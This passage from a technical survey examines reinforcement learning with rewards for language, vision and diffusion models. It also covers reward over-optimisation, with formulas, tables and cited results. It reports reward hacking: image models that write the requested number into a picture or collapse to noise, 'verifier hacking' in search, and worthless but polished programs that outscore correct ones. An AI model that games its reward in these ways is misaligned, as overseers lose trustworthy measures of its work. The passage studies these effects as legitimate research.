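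Across the wider benchmark, trained models also did better on harder versions of familiar tasks and on new combinations of skills they had practised separately. They mostly failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

ProRL (2025), an earlier Nvidia project, argued that reinforcement learning can expand what a model solves if training continues for much longer than usual. Sun and colleagues cite its gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the starting model did poorly. They add that evidence for expansion often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what produced a new skill. Their invented language avoids this problem but is much narrower than mathematics or ordinary programming.

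### Teachers and partial credit

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model to help a student model with problems at the edge of its ability. Each of the method's three rounds starts with 256 samples per training problem, to find the problems that the student rarely or never solves. The teacher writes solutions to ten problems of each kind, and the researchers fine-tune the student on these 20 solutions. They then use GRPO to train the student on a range of problems chosen to suit its current level.

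Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely, raising pass@256 in seven of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark and lowering it in six. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, but with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 it fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

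Before training, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed a problem on all 256 attempts. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these cases, and the published totals imply that they failed 38 others they had solved before. Chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so training expanded the set of problems the models could solve within 256 attempts.

The reward may not have caused this improvement. Learning from 20 teacher solutions per round is small-scale distillation, and distillation alone can expand what a model solves. Formatting may also have played a part, because some starting scores are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems with one attempt. Many of its answers may have been cut off or written in a form that the checker could not read.

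The largest lead for a trained model comes from *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models to write formal specifications in Lean, which define a program's valid inputs and correct outputs. Each specification had to agree with a set of test cases and be accepted by several language models acting as judges. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples, then applied reinforcement learning.

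Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 18.7% for the fine-tuned model to 65.7% for the final model. The final model solved 88.2% of the 300 test problems with 8 samples, more than the 85.7% that the fine-tuned model solved with 256, and their pass@k curves do not cross at any k up to 256. With 256 samples per problem, the final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

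The reward gave partial credit based on which check a specification failed first. In 37% of the groups, no specification passed every check, but with partial credit, 87.9% of these groups still contained differences in reward to learn from. The model also practised repairing its own failed attempts using Lean's error messages, which give more information than a pass or fail result.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing abilities reliable, but larger, stronger models had already written part of the model's fine-tuning data. Experts also reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed only 90. Wrong specifications may be most likely to be accepted on hard problems, so some of the 33 could be false successes.

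### A benchmark built from failures

Mayilvahanan and colleagues built the MATH-Beyond benchmark to measure expansion directly. They started from 53,682 mathematics problems and kept a sample of those that had whole-number answers and that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times. They also required at least one of two stronger OpenAI models to reach the listed answer, which removed many problems with faulty answer keys. They then drew 1,024 samples per problem from each of 21 open models with at most 8 billion parameters. At least one model failed on each of 181 problems, and all 11 base models failed on the same 41.

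A developer can test a trained version of any base model in the study on the problems that the base model failed. The base model's score on these problems is zero by construction, so every problem the trained version solves counts as expansion. The ProRL model performed poorly on the benchmark even with 1,024 samples, as did DeepScaleR-1.5B, another small model trained with reinforcement learning. ProRL's long training may therefore have expanded what the model could do on some puzzles without helping much with hard school mathematics.

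Part of the poor result on the full set of 181 problems comes from how the team chose them. One failure by any model was enough to include a problem, and the trained models were among those tested. The separate sets for each base model avoid this bias, but they can include problems that the base model failed by chance. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and would probably solve it in the next 1,024. A fresh round of samples from the base model is therefore a fairer baseline than zero.

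### How training loses rare solutions

With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives correct answers at least as much probability as the original model does, so it cannot cause shrinkage. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the shrinkage to the small groups of sampled answers used in real training. The losses should fall mainly on what Zhou calls boundary prompts, where the base model's success rate is between about 0.2% and 10%.

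On the prompts where correct answers are rarer, most groups of eight contain none. Meanwhile, updates on other prompts change the shared parameters and concentrate the model's distribution. If a rare solution becomes much rarer before any group includes it, training may never reinforce it.

Zhou tested a safeguard called *base anchoring*. For each training prompt, the program draws eight answers from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO runs as usual. If none is, the program ignores the reward for that prompt and only penalises the model for moving away from the base model. This protected about 70% of the prompts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The figures for full GRPO and for anchoring the risky prompts are averages of three runs, and the other trained models had one run each.

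| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, stopped after 300 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every prompt | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| GRPO without the risky prompts | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, random prompts anchored | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| GRPO, risky prompts anchored | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The overall shrinkage under GRPO is only 0.8 points, about as large as the variation between runs, and there was none on MATH500. The loss is much clearer on boundary prompts in a separate set of diagnostic problems, where pass@256 fell by 39 points with GRPO and rose by 1.7 with anchoring. However, these percentages need confirmation because the paper's counts are inconsistent. It lists 654 lost boundary problems per GRPO run but only 201 lost problems of all kinds.

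The single runs suggest remedies that need less compute. Stopping after 300 steps gave the same pass@1 as the full run and a higher pass@256, so the last 700 steps may have reduced coverage without improving the first answer. Leaving out the risky prompts achieved about half of anchoring's gain in pass@256. Anchoring did almost nothing for problems the base model could not solve. It mostly preserves solutions the model already has, whereas MaxRL gives rare successes more weight once they appear.

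### Must every gain have a cost?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses follow from the way probability works. In Liu's mathematical model, a generator has a fixed set of strategies. It uses strategy j with probability w_j on every problem, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj. The success rate on problem x is then

p_x = Σ w_j q_xj

Reward fine-tuning moves probability towards the strategies with the highest average success. Suppose one strategy always solves eight of ten problems and never the other two, while a second always solves those two and never the other eight. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and almost certainly solves all ten problems within 64 samples per problem. If training raises the first strategy's share to 99%, pass@1 rises to 79.4%, but pass@64 falls to 89.5%.

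The theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. The strategies' shares of probability add up to 1, so if one strategy gains probability, another loses it, and success falls on the problems that only the losing strategy can solve. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on some problem. To show that the pass@k curves also cross, Liu further assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the base model's hardest problems.

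The theorem also holds under a slightly weaker assumption. If each of ten strategies solves its own problems at least half the time, it is enough that each of the other nine solves those problems less than about 2.8% of the time. This is still a demanding condition for mathematics, where several methods often work on the same problem.

It is not enough for each strategy to be the best at something, as one of Liu's own counterexamples shows:

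| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If a model that uses strategy A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time switches entirely to C, its success rate stays at 0.96 on the first problem, rises from 0.94 to 0.96 on the second, and rises from 0.50 to 1 on the third. Pass@1 rises by 17.3 points, and the success rate doesn't fall on any problem. The same happens whenever a model switches entirely to a strategy that is at least as good as the others on every problem.

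A model also loses nothing if it can choose its strategy separately for each problem. In the example with ten problems, a model that recognised the two types could use the right strategy each time and solve all ten on the first attempt. Language models fall somewhere in between. They read the problem before choosing an approach, but they use the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can make the model worse at another.

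The theorem also assumes that each strategy's success rate, q_xj, stays fixed, so it does not cover training that changes these rates by reducing arithmetic slips or teaching a new method. The Manufactoria result is hard to explain without such a change, since no mixture of strategies that all fail can solve every puzzle.

Liu did not train a language model but compared the theory with Zhou's published curves. The GRPO curve crosses the base model's once, between 64 and 256 samples, as the theory allows. The anchored model stays above the base model at every number of samples tested. Liu suggests that it would fall below the base model with more samples, but nobody has checked. The claim that reinforcement learning cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve therefore holds for models that meet the theorem's conditions, but nobody has shown that language models generally meet them.

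### When to expect each outcome

The most useful thing to know before reward fine-tuning is the share of problems the base model solves at least once in k samples, for large k. If it already solves nearly all of them within a few hundred samples, training can do little except make those solutions more reliable. If it never solves certain problems and the reward is pass-or-fail, it can learn to solve them only if training on other problems helps.

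In the clearest cases of expansion, the model learned from more than a pass or fail on its own answers. Sun and colleagues gave partial credit, Cai and colleagues added a teacher's solutions, and Wang and colleagues combined partial credit with error messages. Models also have more to gain on tasks unlike their original training data, such as the invented programming language. Because the studies differ in many ways at once, these patterns are better for predicting results than for identifying causes.

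Shrinkage is most likely when a run continues after pass@1 has stopped improving, and when many problems have success rates well below one in the group size, so that their solutions rarely appear during training. A developer can check for such problems by drawing a few hundred samples per problem from the base model before training. If the model solves nearly every problem within those samples, power sampling may provide much of the same gain without training.

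## Image generators and vision models

Likelihood training has the same weakness when the output is an image or a set of labels for one. Labels are the simpler case because a model can generate them as a sequence of tokens, like a sentence.

### Labelling photographs

In object detection, a model lists the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each. It can write a box as a few tokens, with each coordinate rounded to one of 1,000 values, plus one token for the kind of object and one for the model's confidence. Likelihood training teaches the model to reproduce the boxes that human annotators drew, but users care about other things, such as how many of the objects it finds.

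*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses REINFORCE to tune models already trained by likelihood. For each photograph, the program draws two outputs and multiplies the gradient of the first output's log-probability by the first output's reward minus the second's. The second output's reward is the baseline, so the first output becomes more probable only if its reward is higher.

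Researchers compute the usual vision metrics over a whole dataset, but REINFORCE needs a reward for each photograph, so the team designed substitutes:

- **Recall** is the share of real objects that the model finds. The reward was the number of objects matched by a box, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box.
- **Panoptic quality** measures how well a model assigns every pixel to an object or a background region. The reward added up the overlaps between matching regions and subtracted 0.3 for each predicted region that matched nothing.
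- **Mean average precision**, or mAP, also depends on how well the model's confidence ranks its boxes. The team used a refined recall reward and separately taught the model to predict how well each box would fit.

All three tests used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

| Metric | After likelihood training | After reward tuning | What the likelihood model did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
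| Recall, up to 100 boxes | 54.4% | 68.4% | Missed many objects |
| mAP | 39.2% | 54.3% | Missed objects and ranked its boxes poorly |
| Panoptic quality | 43.1% | 46.1% | Drew incoherent regions, especially for small objects |

The missed objects may have the same cause as the empty translations described earlier. Suppose that after three boxes there is a 75% chance that the annotators marked another object, but its first coordinate is equally likely to be any of ten values. Each value then has a probability of 7.5%, while the token that ends the list has 25%, so greedy decoding, which the team used, ends the list. Pix2seq, an earlier detector, was trained with fake boxes added to the data to counter the shortage of boxes. With a network of the same size, it reached an mAP of 47.1%, about 7 points below the reward-tuned model.

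The team also tuned a model that adds colour to black-and-white photographs, because likelihood training had led it to produce faded colours. The reward was the share of vividly coloured pixels multiplied by a measure of how varied the hues were. After 1,000 training steps, the share of vivid pixels had risen from 46% to 97%. The reward doesn't compare the colours with the original photograph, so a purple banana scores as high as a yellow one. The result therefore shows that training can raise the score, but it is little evidence that the colours are right.

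Image captioning shows the reward tail most directly. The reward was CIDEr, which measures overlap with several human captions and gives more weight to unusual words. Tuning raised the score of the smaller of two models from 120.0 to 134.5. Pinto and colleagues then drew 10,000 captions per image from this model before and after tuning. More than half of the captions scored above 125 after tuning, compared with fewer than 5% before. But the best 1% before tuning scored very highly, so the likelihood-trained model could already write excellent captions. Those captions could not be identified by the model's own probabilities, and even the most probable of its 10,000 captions scored much worse than the tuned model's.

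### What a diffusion model minimises

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise rather than write tokens. During training, the program adds random noise ε to an image x to get a noisy version z = αx + σε, and the network computes an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared error, ‖ε̂ − ε‖². To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually over a few dozen steps.

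Calculating the exact probability of a finished image is impractical, but there is a formula for a lower bound on its log-likelihood. In *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, Kingma and Gao (2023) show that all the common diffusion losses are versions of

½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ

Here λ = log(α²/σ²) measures how strong the image is relative to the noise, and w(λ) is the loss's weight on errors at that level. If w is 1 everywhere, minimising the loss maximises the likelihood bound. Popular losses use other weights. The table compares three weightings, scaled to equal 1 where image and noise are equally strong.

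| State of the image | λ | Likelihood bound | Common noise-prediction loss | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | −4 | 1 | 0.27 | 7.4 |
| Equal parts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly noisy | 4 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Almost clean | 8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When an image is almost free of noise, the remaining errors are in details too faint for most viewers to notice. The likelihood bound gives these errors full weight, while the popular losses give them very little. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) reports that dropping the bound's weights in this way gave better samples. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports its best log-likelihoods from optimising the bound directly. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that stricter likelihood training often makes the images worse. Image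 researchers had therefore moved away from pure likelihood before they began training with rewards.

The departure is smaller than it looks, though. Write L(t) for the KL divergence between the true noising process and the model's version of it, from noise level t upwards. Kingma and Gao use integration by parts to turn the loss into

∫ (dw/dt) L(t) dt + w(λ_max) L(0) + constant

where λ_max belongs to the cleanest images. Each L(t) is, up to a constant, a negative likelihood bound for images with noise level t. If the weight never falls as the noise increases, every L(t) has a positive or zero coefficient, and the loss amounts to likelihood training on noisy copies of the data. Flow matching meets this condition. The common noise-prediction loss does not, because its weight falls again for the noisiest images.

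Replacing the weights in that loss with ones that meet the condition improved the FID of a model trained on small ImageNet pictures from 1.85 to 1.68. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The same change worsened FID from 1.43 to 1.55 for another model design, so the theory does not determine which weights give the best pictures.

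### Guidance

Even with these weights, unassisted samples from diffusion models are often poor. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, attribute this to the same mode-covering behaviour seen in likelihood training. The data contain too few examples of rarer kinds of image for the model to learn to draw them well. The model still gives these images some probability but spreads it too widely, so it sometimes produces broken images.

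Developers usually deal with this by *classifier-free guidance*. They train the network to denoise both with the prompt and without it. At each generation step, the program combines the two predictions, D₁ with the prompt and D₀ without:

D = D₀ + w (D₁ − D₀)

At w = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and a larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. At each noise level, the program then pushes the image towards higher values of

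p(x | c) × p(c | x)^(w−1)

where c is the prompt and p(c | x) is the probability that an image x belongs to it. Suppose one picture would be recognised as a palace with probability 0.9 and a more unusual one with probability 0.3. At w = 4, guidance favours the first by an extra factor of 3³ = 27. The images look more typical and less varied. The finished images do not follow this formula exactly, because the adjusted distributions at different noise levels do not fit together into a single noising process. High values of w can also oversaturate the colours.

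Karras and colleagues argue that the prompt is only part of the explanation. Denoising without a prompt is harder, so D₀ is also a worse model and spreads its probability even more widely around the real images. Moving away from D₀ therefore moves the sample away from errors that both predictions share. To isolate this effect, they replaced D₀ with a smaller, less-trained model that received the same prompt, which they call *autoguidance*. The table gives FID on 512-by-512-pixel ImageNet images.

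| Method | Small model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| The same, at some noise levels only | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Another test of the explanation damaged a good model on purpose. Randomly switching off 5% of the model's internal signals worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10% switched off, whose own FID was 15.00, lowered its FID to 2.55. When the two models had different kinds of damage, guidance did not help. This is strong evidence that guidance can work by exaggerating the difference between a model and a worse one with the same faults.

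FID also rewards variety, so it may overstate autoguidance's advantage for someone who wants a single typical picture. The method also needs a second, separately trained model, as *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) points out. For the small model in the table, the second model added only 3.6% to the training compute, but the developers of large public generators rarely release suitable weaker versions.

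### Choosing the starting noise

Many samplers are random only in their starting noise, so each starting noise produces exactly one image. Best-of-N is then a search for good starting noise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, using FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 200 varied prompts. They had enough compute for 96 candidates per prompt and chose among them using different automatic scores, including CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and ImageReward, which predicts people's overall preferences. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the chosen pictures out of 100.

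| Score used to choose | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Choosing pictures by their looks slightly worsened their match with the prompt, and vice versa. On ImageNet, choosing each picture by how confidently a classifier recognised it also made the set less varied. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". The damage stayed small because search does not change the model, so every chosen picture is one the model could already produce. They also tried searching only near one starting noise, which preserved more variety but usually raised the scores less.

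Search can also make up for a smaller model. With search, PixArt-Σ reached a grade of 85.6 using about 9% of the computation that FLUX needs for one picture, compared with 84.3 for FLUX without search. Scoring the candidates also takes time. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, cut the combined time for generating and scoring by 63.3% by scoring the generator's internal signals instead of finished pictures.

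### Denoising as a series of decisions

REINFORCE needs the gradient of an output's log-probability, which is impractical to compute for a whole diffusion image. Black and colleagues get around this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Given a noisy picture x_t, many samplers draw the next one, x_{t−1}, from a bell curve whose centre μ the network predicts and whose width σ is fixed. The log-probability of that one step is easy to compute:

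log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The reward arrives only at the end, and the policy gradient multiplies it by the sum of the gradients for all the steps. If a random nudge at some step was part of a successful picture, training moves the predicted centre towards where the nudge went. The main version of their method, *denoising diffusion policy optimization* or DDPO, works as follows:

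1. Draw 256 images from the current model in 50 steps each, and save every intermediate picture.
2. Score the finished images. From each score, subtract the running average for that prompt, then divide by the standard deviation.
3. For each saved step, divide its probability under the current parameters by its probability when it was drawn.
4. Adjust the parameters to raise this ratio for images with positive scores and lower it for the others. Stop pushing on a step once its ratio has moved more than 0.0001 from 1 in the intended direction.
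5. Do this four times, on 64 images each time, then discard the images and start again.

Black and colleagues applied DDPO to Stable Diffusion 1.4. It raised rewards more than the main alternative, which trains the model on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss and gives more weight to images with higher rewards. In one experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The image model had no successes at first on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", but it improved on them because training on easier prompts changed parameters that all prompts share. The effects also extended to animals and activities outside the training prompts.

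Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although nobody had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because cartoons of animals doing human activities are more common in the training data than photographs of them, or because LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily.

Longer training produced clearer failures. With a reward for images that are hard to compress, the model eventually produced pure noise. With a reward for showing the right number of animals, it learned to write the number in the picture instead. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and the text misled LLaVA about the number. For each method, the team looked at the pictures and chose the last model saved before they began to deteriorate.

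### Gradients and preferences

A picture is made of continuous values, so if the reward is a neural network, developers can calculate how each pixel should change to raise it. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how a method called DRaFT carries these gradients back through the denoising steps. The gradients give the model much more information per image than a single reward score, but they can also lead training to tiny pixel changes that raise the reward without improving the picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DRaFT's developers sometimes saw images become less varied and take on visual patterns specific to the reward.

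*FAIL* (2026) similarly reports that training on the gradient of HPSv3, a learned measure of human preference, raised the HPSv3 score but significantly worsened two other quality measures. To fix this, the paper adds a second network that learns to tell generated images from the desired ones. This network keeps learning as the generator changes, so it is harder to exploit than a fixed reward.

Other methods, including Diffusion-DPO, train directly on people's choices between two images. Search can still improve a model trained this way. Ma and colleagues measured a version of Stable Diffusion XL with PickScore, a learned predictor of people's choices. Diffusion-DPO had raised the model's score from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it further to 23.54. But the search used PickScore as one of the scores for choosing images, so part of that gain was guaranteed.

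### Flow-GRPO and its successors

Many recent generators use *flow matching*. Training mixes an image x₀ with noise x₁ in proportions 1 − t and t, and a network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To generate an image, the program draws random noise and follows the predicted direction v backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. After drawing the noise, it makes no more random choices that further training could reinforce.

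Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add noise to every step:

x ← x + [v + (σ²/2t)(x + (1 − t)v)] Δt + σ √|Δt| ε

Δt is negative because t is falling, and ε is fresh random noise. The σ² term corrects for the added noise so that, with very small steps, the mix of pictures at each t stays the same as before. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve, so GRPO can work much as it does for text, reinforcing the steps that led to the better images in each group. Using 10 steps instead of 40 during training made training more than four times as fast, and the finished model still used 40 steps.

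The rewards were mostly simple rules applied to the output of an object detector or a text reader. If a prompt specified N objects and the picture showed M, the reward for counting was 1 − |M − N|/N. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95%. Its accuracy at writing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. After training on prompts with two to four objects, it drew the correct number 48% of the time when prompted for five or six, up from 13%.

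Liu and colleagues ran the training with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality, and higher scores are better.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | DeQA on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 4.07 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 |

The KL penalty preserved image quality without lowering GenEval accuracy, though training took longer. When the reward was PickScore, the model kept its image quality even without the penalty, but different starting noises produced nearly identical pictures. The penalty did more here than stopping early, since the penalised model reached the same reward with far less damage. Some work on language models suggests that a KL penalty does little more than early stopping.

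Variety has remained a problem for Flow-GRPO's successors. Researchers often monitor the entropy of a text model's choices for signs of collapse. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that, in flow models, variety can collapse while this entropy stays constant. A flow model's choices at each step follow a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its width. The noise schedule fixes that width, so the entropy stays the same even when every path leads to a similar picture. The paper proposes rewarding variety in how the images look.

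*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys other fixes. GARDO reduces the reward for images whose scores are uncertain. Another method protects variety by adding the forward KL from real data, the quantity that likelihood training minimises, to the objective. Some successors instead aim to make training more efficient, such as *OP-GRPO* (2026), which corrects for the mismatch when a model trains on images from an earlier version of itself.

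### Code that draws a picture

A vector graphic in SVG format is a short program that lists shapes, which a browser draws as a picture. Likelihood training scores the code token by token, but users look only at the picture. If an extra digit changes a circle's radius from 40 to 400, the circle may cover everything else, even though nearly every token is right. Conversely, two files that list the same non-overlapping shapes in different orders have very different text but produce the same picture.

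*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models that convert an image into SVG code. Ordinary training never shows the model the picture its code produces. Here, the model writes several versions of the code, each version is rendered, and the model is rewarded according to how closely the result resembles the original image. This clearly outperformed fine-tuning on example code. DRaFT passes gradients from the picture back to the model, which is impossible here because the code is made of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning works without those gradients because it needs only the score.

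A reward of this kind comes after the whole file is finished. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) instead shows the model its partly drawn picture before it writes each new piece of code. This resembles a remedy for exposure bias, since the model receives the rendered result of its earlier code while it can still adjust what it writes next. Developers can combine this method with a reward.

### How images differ from text

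Detectors and captioning models are similar to language models, and methods for text transfer to them almost unchanged. Diffusion and flow models differ more, first in how their probabilities can be used. A language model can rank its own answers by log-probability, which often helps in mathematics. An image's log-probability is hard to compute and depends heavily on faint detail. Guidance compares two predictions instead. Karras and colleagues tried a closer equivalent of lowering the temperature in a small two-dimensional example, and the samples left out the outer parts of the data. They report that images made this way tend to be oversimplified.

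Rewards also tend to be less reliable for images. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but checking even the number of turtles in a picture requires a vision model, which can be wrong. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that models trained with a wide range of rewards learned to produce unrealistic pictures full of visual flaws.

Losing variety also matters differently for images than for proofs, where one correct answer is enough and variety helps mainly by raising the chance of finding it. Someone who asks for four pictures of a palace usually wants to choose among different ones. A model that draws the same excellent palace every time doesn't give them that choice, even if each picture gets the highest possible reward.

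## What happens when the reward is imperfect

So far we have assumed that the reward is accurate, but most rewards only approximate what users want, just as likelihood does. A search for the highest-scoring output may therefore find one that was scored too highly. *Over-optimisation* means increasing a measured reward so far that the quality it was meant to measure falls.

### A scorer with a blind spot

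Suppose that in the programming exercise, the scorer is a reward model that reads the code without running it. As before, 1% of programs are fully correct and score 1, and 9% handle half the cases and score 0.5. But one program in 1,000 is worthless and looks so polished that it scores 1.5. Best-of-N returns a correct program only if the samples include at least one correct program and no fakes. The probability of this is

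0.999^N − 0.989^N

The first term is the chance of drawing no fakes, and the second is the chance of drawing neither a fake nor a correct program.

| Samples drawn | Returns a correct program | Returns a fake | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 57% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 240 | 72% | 21% | 1.07 | 0.75 |
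| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 1.32 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 1.50 | under 0.001 |

The average score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. But a user who draws 1,000 samples gets no better programs than one who draws 10.

Training against this scorer has the same problem. With β = 0.185, the optimal KL-penalised policy produces fakes 43% of the time and correct programs 29% of the time, whereas with an accurate scorer it would produce correct programs 50% of the time. Methods that give extra weight to rare high scores, such as TailRL, would also give it to the fakes.

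### Measuring the rise and fall

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

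The gold score rose at first and later fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gold score followed

- best-of-N: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted numbers. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and by 60,000 samples it has lost 7% of its peak value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

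Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the team warned that this could depend on the training settings.

Random noise in the scores cannot easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in score is then a real gain in quality, so noise makes the improvement smaller but never turns it into a fall. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as the polished fakes.

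Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO-style methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data support

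A developer would like to know in advance when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the amount of data behind the reward model. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response could answer a new prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. Even a perfect ranking of those responses only lets the generator pick the best one, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

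The achievable gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests setting K near log(pM), since a smaller K gives up some of the achievable gain and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They measured the best gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The team tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of existing samples, and did not train a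 generator.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Developers use a KL penalty partly because they hope the reward model stays accurate near the original generator. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the scorer's error. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

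Suppose each output of the original generator has a 1/t² chance of a measured reward above t. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million samples. Suppose a second generator produces such outputs 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the first. These outputs add at least 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 to its average measured reward, but the KL divergence between the two generators is only about 0.04 nats. If the threshold were a million, the second generator could add 5 by producing outputs above it 0.0005% of the time, and the KL divergence would be about 0.00007 nats.

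A generator can therefore raise its average measured reward by any amount while its KL divergence stays close to zero. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality does not improve. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the first of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 5 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

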